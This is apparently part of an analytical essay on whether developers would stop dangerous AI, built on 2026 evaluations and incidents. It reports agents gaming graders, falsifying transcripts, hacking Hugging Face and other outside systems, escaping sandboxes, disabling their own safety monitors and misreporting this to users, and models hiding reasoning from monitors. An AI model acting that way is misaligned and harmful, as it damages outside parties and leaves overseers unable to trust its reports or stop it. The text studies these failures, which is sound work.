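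In one test, an automatic reviewer refused the model permission to do something. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a very similar request, and Astra never did. In another test, the model met a barrier such as a denied login while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

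The hardest test gave the models hacking exercises that they could rarely or never solve, with an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and legitimately solved the exercise in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI designed the test after a real incident in July 2026. Its training penalises cheating in general, but the company reports that it did not train Astra on decoys to prepare it for this test.

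These large improvements from one model to the next are evidence that developers can correct a fault once they have seen it, as Pinker expected. But the tests do not involve shutdown, and OpenAI warns that Astra's rate of zero on two planted decoys doesn't establish that it would respect every limit in the real world. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, Astra still caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

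### Tests that the model recognises

Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A single run doesn't show how typical this increase is, but it does suggest that a test that worked well early in training may be much less informative by the end.

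OpenAI's card for Astra includes results from Apollo, which had three days to test a near-final version. At the same setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend, because Astra so often recognised the tests and the testing time was so short.

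The effect of test awareness depends on what share of tests the model recognises. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of the situations it believes are real, but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers see it misbehave 5% of the time and still catch the problem easily. If it recognises 95% of them, they see a rate of 0.5%, which they might dismiss as noise, and if it recognises all of them, they see no misbehaviour. A figure like Astra's 50.6% would be tolerable if it covered every case of recognition, but it counts only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

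A test built from real work is harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, with another AI model simulating the results of their actions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, for actions such as using a secret credential without permission and changing a safeguard to finish a job. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work, so the models detected some difference in the simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The improvement therefore isn't explained by the tasks where a model mentioned a test, though suspicion that the models didn't express might explain it.

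Silent reasoning is becoming more of a problem. OpenAI reports that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and that it has more control over what it writes. In one evaluation, Astra wrote disproportionately little in its chain of thought when it knew a monitor was reading it, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the chain of thought. If future models mention testing less often, developers will not know whether the models suspect tests less often or just don't write their suspicions down. Researchers have also found models that deliberately underperform or feign compliance, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could underperform undetected in tests where the company pushed it to evade monitoring.

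Testers can't easily remove every clue. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on an open-source agent it had put in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers also can't rely on asking a model whether it has behaved. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its hacking evaluations had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their chains of thought often contained nothing about it.

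Every model cheated, which counts in favour of the shutdown claim because it means misbehaviour is still common and people can still find it. AISI found it by examining what the models did. This works for actions that plainly break the rules, but OpenAI notes that some subtle sabotage looks like an honest mistake unless the model's reasoning shows it was deliberate.

### Skills for acting outside the laboratory

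A developer also needs to know how much harm a system could do by the time its behaviour causes alarm. Self-replication is one of the most important abilities in this respect, because an agent that has copied its weights to another computer and started itself there can keep running after its developer has stopped the original.

AISI's benchmark for this ability, RepliBench, tests component skills separately. In controlled settings, success on such skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to Palisade's summary of research from May 2025, agents could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves and copy model weights out of systems with simple security, but they could not reliably set up copies that would last.

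An agent's chance of self-replicating can differ widely from its success rate on the component skills. If it needed five separate skills and had a 60% chance with each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If it could try each step three times, its chance would rise to about 94% per step and about 72% for all five. The real figure depends largely on whether a failed attempt alerts somebody. Benchmarks don't usually include a security team that responds, so they can't provide that figure.

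Other skills improved over the same period. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports AISI's findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the length of some hacking tasks they could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

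This record supports the view that parts of a dangerous ability appear before the whole, and that testers can watch it develop. It also puts a rough limit of two years on the time available. That is enough to redesign a sandbox, but it is short compared with the time virus researchers and governments took to agree on rules for their own dangerous work.

### A simulated attack on outside targets

Skills tests show what a model can do when asked. In September 2026 AISI reported on whether models would attack targets without being asked. The institute gave models a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the responses from the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI based the scenario on real incidents from earlier that year.

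According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created false identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the rates apply to the model without those safeguards, not to the product customers receive.

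In OpenAI's own decoy test, Sol had attacked the decoy in more than half of its runs and Astra in none, whereas Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's simulation. Both tests gave a model an impossible or very difficult exercise and a forbidden shortcut. A developer who had run only OpenAI's test might have concluded that the fault was gone. Skill could explain part of the difference, since AISI's figure counts completed attacks and Astra is the more capable hacker. Either way, a model's success in one test of restraint is weak evidence of how it will do in a slightly different one.

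Small changes in the rules also had large effects. In earlier AISI results included in OpenAI's card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. As in the shutdown experiments, a clear instruction removed nearly all of the unwanted behaviour. But developers can write such an instruction only for a danger they have thought of, and at a rate of 2 in 500, a million similar tasks would still produce about 4,000 failures.

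Astra also asked for permission, which the older models never did. It tried to do so in 81% of a subset of runs that AISI examined. In the off-switch game, the human decides at this point, but AISI's simulation returned an automatic message telling the model to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer could therefore have stopped many of these attacks by having someone available to refuse, though that would remove much of the benefit of an agent that works for hours without supervision.

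AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes to be unreal, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it expects no one to get hurt. If it mistakes a real environment for a test, it could do real damage.

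The simulation revealed a danger before Astra's public release, as the shutdown claim requires. OpenAI included AISI's findings in the card it published on release day, and judged that better overall behaviour, monitoring and other safeguards made release acceptable. In this case, early detection led to precautions rather than withdrawal. That may have been reasonable, but it is a weaker response than the claim describes.

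### When models outgrow the tests

Testers can tell that a system is still too weak to be dangerous only if it fails their hardest tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result shows only that its ability is above the range the test can measure.

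AISI had a similar experience with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, though its median run took 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

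A company's real network would be harder in some respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations:

- OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and so was one of the protections built into Windows;
- nobody was defending the network, apart from automatic software;
- the network was small, with no real users;
- a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

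Britain's National Cyber Security Centre adds that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or escape the notice of a capable security team. However, AISI describes the results as a minimum and believes that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Its earlier research showed that a model's measured ability rises when it can use more computing power, so a developer who tests with little computing power may think a system is weaker than it is.

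The results went from no successes with Sol to success in every completed run with its successor. A test scored only as pass or fail can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), while one that completes each step 99% of the time will succeed in about 82% (0.99²⁰). Testers can spot this progress earlier by recording how far each model gets, because complete successes may be almost absent until a model is close to having the full ability.

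Part of the case for early warning has nevertheless held up. Models resisted shutdown in 2025, when Palisade judged them too weak to threaten anyone and found that they could reliably solve only hacking challenges that took a person an hour or less. Zero Energy fell about 17 months later, which demonstrated serious hacking ability. Developers used some of the time in between to make their models more obedient. Nobody can yet say whether the next interval will be as long, partly because AISI and METR need new tests to measure it.

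Harder tests are riskier to run because testers have to give a capable system more realistic surroundings and more time to explore them. During one of its routine hacking evaluations in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test.

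## Test systems that acted outside their limits in 2026

AISI's discovery was one of many that year. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also left their test environments and reached other people's computers, and their developers often learned of it only afterwards. These incidents test the shutdown claim more directly than any experiment, because test systems actually misbehaved while staff were responsible for stopping them. The best documented is a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts a large online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had its first chance to prevent the attack in May.

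### The attack on Hugging Face

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the first signs to 8 May. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried to break into an internal service that agents used to install software. It failed, but within days other agents were leaving notes for one another on the same service, at first to ask for missing files. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange notes, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The service stayed in use, and a month later agents were misusing it again.

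The May events and the July attack came from different workloads. On 26 May, for example, some agents used other people's accounts to post material on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. But OpenAI trained the model that led that attack while agents could still use the message board and reach the internet, so the model may have learned during training what it later did under evaluation.

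On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator's rights over the internal service. A security alarm went off the next day. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Shutting down one evaluation would have been easy, but they didn't think the behaviour was serious enough.

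The agents then generated so much traffic that the service broke down late on 4 July. After another alarm, staff found that the agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June.

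On 8 July the agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as a second, undetected breakout, two days after staff cleaned up the first. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code in 41 parts of the system that serves its datasets, copied four private collections of source code and took some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator rights on several groups of machines.

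Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on 16 July and said its own AI tools had helped detect and investigate it, but it did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

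On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's own research systems finally led to a stop. Agents running a different internal model had found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights. While investigating, staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Staff stopped the evaluations and began containing the damage on 20 July, a week after that intrusion had ended. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

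Stopping everything took several more days. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July they had moved the weights to restricted storage and believed they had shut down every job using that family of models. They later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI withdrew the model but did not destroy it.

### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

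Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks it did not. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but carried it out anyway.

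These agents went outside their limits when they faced an exam they couldn't pass honestly, whereas an AI making Bostrom's treacherous turn would wait until nobody could stop it. They left an enormous written record of their plans. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to deceive the automatic grader, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Anyone who had read the message board on 10 July would have seen what was happening, so the failure had more to do with people not paying attention than with the agents hiding their plans.

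However, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Unless the two organisations mean different records, they disagree about whether a developer could have trusted its records.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which excluded the events in May and the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR couldn't establish why many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down. OpenAI's staff cannot have ended the attack deliberately, because they didn't learn of it until a week later.

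### What OpenAI could have noticed

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had the alerts and staff observations described above, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the researchers running the evaluation never learned from OpenAI's monitoring that their agents were attacking another company.

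The training records, which OpenAI examined in detail only after the attack, also contained warning signs. In one of the runs that produced the model, agents increasingly explored parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common as before, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The training program sometimes rewarded this behaviour, and so reinforced it, because it scored agents on their results and not on how they reached them.

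Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The evaluation's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Developers can remove some impossible tasks from their tests, but people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work.

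OpenAI had run the evaluation without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found that the instructions and software in its coding product could cut the models' rate of breaking into off-limits systems by more than 99%, and that the product's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The shutdown claim depends on developers watching their prototypes especially closely, but in July OpenAI was guarding its test systems less closely than its released ones.

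OpenAI's usual way of handling misbehaviour may explain part of the delay. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company acknowledges that before July it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. It had treated such misbehaviour largely as a research question to write up in publications, but it handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident. Researchers who see a fault as something to study may not treat it as an emergency.

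### An automatic stop that failed

OpenAI announced better security and monitoring on 18 August. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that another agent got out of its sandbox on 20 September. OpenAI had given the agent a search task in a training environment without internet access. The agent found an unguarded route out and began questioning a public chatbot.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian summary of OpenAI's own report, monitoring flagged the activity about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began looking into it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, an Israeli news article, reports that an automatic mechanism should have ended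 the run but did not work as expected, and a staff member eventually ended it by hand. Mediafax does not mention the automatic mechanism but reports that the delay led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening.

The harm appears to have been slight. Srugim reports that the agent sent at least 20 questions, some of which simply tested the connection, such as asking for the capital of France. Detection was also much faster than in July, when eleven days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the alarm that led to a stop. But two and a half hours is more than three times as long as Knight Capital took to stop its trading program, and about a fifth of the time OpenAI's agents needed in July to spread through Hugging Face's systems. A more dangerous agent could have done much more harm while a person was already looking at the alert.

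OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. Its monitoring had not always assigned these cases the severity the company expected. When an agent got out but did not find the information it wanted, some alerts wrongly recorded that it had failed to get out. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers, either of which should block that route, and decided not to resume training the model involved. It also paused work with its most capable models more widely.

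### Other cases from the spring and summer

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI made the Hugging Face incident public. The institute was testing whether models could break into a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the safeguards against hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI had told the agents which systems they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

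*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI counted 19 such actions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved manipulating people. This is probably the best example of a stop that worked quickly once somebody knew there was a problem, although the agents had up to three days before anyone knew.

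By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents from evaluations in which its models were mistakenly connected to the internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems then installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information in an outside system after trying and failing to abort. At least two of these models tried to stop or did stop of their own accord, with no one there to help.

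Three of the breaches happened between April and July, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. Anthropic attributed them to failures in the test environment. Security experts replied that the more important lesson was to strengthen controls on what agents can do, Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls*. Both explanations can be true, since a badly configured environment made the breaches possible, but what the models then did depended on how their developer had trained them.

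Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for developers, told OpenAI on 29 July about a similar mistake. It had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access when they did. One model attacked a real website because the site happened to have the same address as the fictional target. Irregular paused the tests. Related incidents in the same environment involved models from other developers. Meta also disclosed a case that summer. Tribune Online reports that in May a Gemini model got out of a badly configured sandbox and broke into three companies' systems.

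OpenAI took much longer to find some of its other incidents. On 18 June one of its agents was looking for figures on public spending on medicines when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened private files as well as public ones, though the Australian authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. By late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, according to Kahn. In some, agents had affected US government websites or leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

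OpenAI first commented publicly on one case in September, after outside researchers had found it and published a report. From May to June, agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that somebody visited the wiki from OpenAI's network on 21 June and that the posting stopped the next day, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI may have noticed the agents by then. If so, the company had another warning three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The founder of a security company, quoted in Paubox's *OpenAI agent took over a small German wiki for three months*, claims instead that no monitoring caught the agents for three months.

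### Cases since October

In October, two OpenAI agents interfered with monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. On 3 October, an employee told an agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent treated this as a reason to switch off alerts to the company's security team. On 6 October, another agent removed a monitor while moving a program, then told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. The company did not yet know whether its models were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring.

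Both models were already available to the public, so they were not strictly test systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that no outside organisation was harmed. The cases still matter for the shutdown claim, because a developer who relies on monitoring to notice danger needs it to stay on. In the shutdown experiments of 2025, models disabled an off switch that researchers had placed within their reach, and these agents did something similar to their monitoring during real work.

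Later that month, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents would respond to an impossible task. It told them to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the mathematics test. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, some of them posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one.

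Epoch noticed the activity and opened a channel for agents to message its staff. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to a test page it had prepared, 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to open confidential logs. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The experimenters had provoked the behaviour with extreme instructions, so the incident shows little about how often agents would do this in ordinary use. It does show that people can lose control of an experiment even when they are looking for misbehaviour.

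On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes two of xAI's released agents, which made 31 failed attempts in five days to get into employees' other accounts, although one owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own.

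### How quickly people noticed and stopped

The time between an agent's first unauthorised action and its discovery ranged from minutes to months.

| Case | First sign | Detection | Stop | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8 May in training, 8 July in the final evaluation | 19 July | 20 July, with one more version shut down on 29 July | Private code and data copied; about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure rebuilt, according to Paubox |
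| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | May | Perhaps 21 June | Posting ended 22 June | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Unclear | Private files opened, but no personal data |
| Anthropic models in outside systems | April | By the end of July for three organisations | Unclear | User data downloaded, records deleted, malicious software installed |
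| AISI's hacking evaluation | Tests began 25 July | 28 July | Within about an hour | 19 unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI agent and the public chatbot | 20 September | After about 15 minutes | After about two and a half hours | At least 20 unauthorised questions |

For three of the cases, the first sign, the detection and the stop are all known, and there is enough detail to compare them with the five conditions. The second condition depends on what counts as serious harm. In the next table, serious harm means major damage to at least one organisation. If it meant a catastrophe, every system was still too weak to cause it.

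| Condition | Hugging Face | AISI's evaluation | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger shows itself | Met, from May | Met, after up to three days | Met, within 15 minutes |
| It does so while the system is too weak to do serious harm | Failed | Met | Met |
| Someone with authority decides to stop | Failed in June, met on 20 July | Met | Met |
| The stop works | Failed on 5 July, met by 29 July | Met | Failed automatically, met by hand |
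| Every other developer stops too | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The Hugging Face case fails the second condition even though the first signs were harmless. On 8 May an OpenAI agent tried to break into an internal service and failed. Two months later, the company's agents had administrator rights inside another firm. As Garfinkel expected, trouble showed up well before a catastrophe, but OpenAI didn't use the two months it had. The stop on 5 July failed because staff closed only particular routes before starting the same kind of evaluation again, and the agents found a different route.

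The fifth condition failed each time because other organisations carried on. AISI started its evaluation days after OpenAI's disclosure, and agents that reportedly ran on a Google model were probing Epoch's website a month after OpenAI's September incident.

### Caught in time, or too late?

These events give a good deal of support to the claim that researchers would shut down dangerous AI. People found the systems and stopped them. The reported harm was mostly to data, accounts and computer systems, and was far less severe than the disasters that worry Carlsmith or Yudkowsky. The agents did not hide their aims very well, and OpenAI never released the model that led the July attack. Molige, who works for a security company, sees some benefit in using controlled tests to find weaknesses before criminals exploit them (*When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, 2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight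 Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". By September, OpenAI's monitoring could notice an escape within minutes.

The cases in the table can also be read as evidence that researchers would act too late, because every system had already acted in the world when somebody stopped it. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare incident from OpenAI almost three months after it happened. California, one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, alleges that the company knowingly tested models with strong hacking skills without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

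OpenAI learned of the July intrusion only after it was over, too late to limit the harm. The harm was still small because the agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and destroying Hugging Face would not have helped them. They had enough access to do more, with administrator's rights in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. A system with the same skills and a more harmful goal could have done much more damage in the same three days.

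The September case is stronger evidence that researchers would stop a dangerous system in time, because people intervened while the agent was still running. But it involved only one agent asking a chatbot questions, and the automatic stop still failed. Faster detection helps only if developers can also stop a system before it does harm, and neither the July nor the September case showed that they can.

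### Incidents that nobody has found or disclosed

These are only the cases that somebody found and made public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. It counts all reported incidents, not only those involving test systems. Because the count relies on reports, a rise could mean that agents are misbehaving more, that more people are using them, or that people are reporting more of what they see.

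Late discoveries and disclosures also make recent months look safer than they were. Anyone who counted June's incidents at the end of July would have missed the Medicare case, which OpenAI had not yet found, and the wiki, which it had not disclosed. Counts for October and November may be incomplete too. A developer that looks harder for incidents will report more of them, so a company with a short list isn't necessarily safer.

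Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in late September, quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew. Many of the episodes may prove trivial. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the chatbot incident. OpenAI did not answer his questions about it. By then the company had notified dozens of outside organisations affected by its agents and expected the rest of its review to take several months.

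## When developers paused training or withdrew a model

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff stopped the set of jobs running their hacking evaluations. Over the next ten weeks, the company went further, pausing much of its training twice and shelving a new model. Anthropic and Meta also held back some of their own work that year. These decisions are the most direct evidence so far of whether the people in charge of a dangerous AI project will stop it when stopping is expensive.

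| Halt in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face | All use of the model that led the attack | Open-ended | Withdrawing a model |
| OpenAI, August | The attack, and signs that the next model was a very capable hacker | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Stopping runs |
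| Anthropic, August | Its models' intrusions into outside systems | Outside hacking evaluations and some training environments | Several weeks | Stopping runs |
| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Withdrawing a model for a time |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Stopping runs |
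| OpenAI, late September | Misbehaviour in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Withdrawing a model |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Postponing a run |
| Anthropic, November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves | Withdrawing models for a time |

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September, and it had earlier stopped using another, long-running model internally. But no developer halted a programme. OpenAI and Anthropic kept developing the same kind of system throughout, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they should. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first,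 he expects great benefits, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A dangerous prototype might not change the company's mind, because Anthropic could conclude that the fault lay in that one model.

### The August pause

After the July attack, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research cluster jobs where they could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

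Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. The pause also applied only to models OpenAI intended to release, not to research models like the one behind the July attack.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. On 26 August, the company wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it wanted more evidence of good behaviour before starting the run, but it didn't specify how much. It started the run two days later, 39 days after staff had connected its agents to the attack. It also reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

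### Restarting without the live internet

OpenAI's second pause began 23 days after that run started. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI instead says the trigger was the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The company resumed training on 1 October and explained its new precautions three weeks later.

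OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live access to the internet. It has saved and indexed a large collection of web pages, and agents practise searching, browsing and using applications inside this copy. Agents may communicate only with other authorised agents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will restore wider access when its safeguards have improved enough, but it hasn't said what those improvements would be.

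By OpenAI's own account, the offline copy existed before the September escape and the agent escaped from it, though some press reports presented the copy as the company's response. OpenAI therefore restarted with a stronger version of an arrangement that had just failed. Whether that was reasonable depends on how thoroughly the company had looked for other weaknesses.

OpenAI searched for flaws using teams of agents built on its best hacking models and a great deal of computing power. After July it had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but had kept some for routine purposes such as logging and checking passwords. The agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services, Business Standard reports. They also escaped from the virtual machines (programs that imitate separate computers) meant to confine them, and found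 a hidden way to communicate with one another. One flaw was in a data-compression tool that many websites use. The tool's developers had corrected the fault in February but had not yet released a new version, so the risk extended well beyond OpenAI.

The company fixed the flaws or tightened restrictions around them, and told its suppliers. It concluded that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The agents might still have been able to get out, so containment depended on the monitors detecting an escape and on somebody then ending the run. In September, a run had continued for more than two hours after monitoring flagged it.

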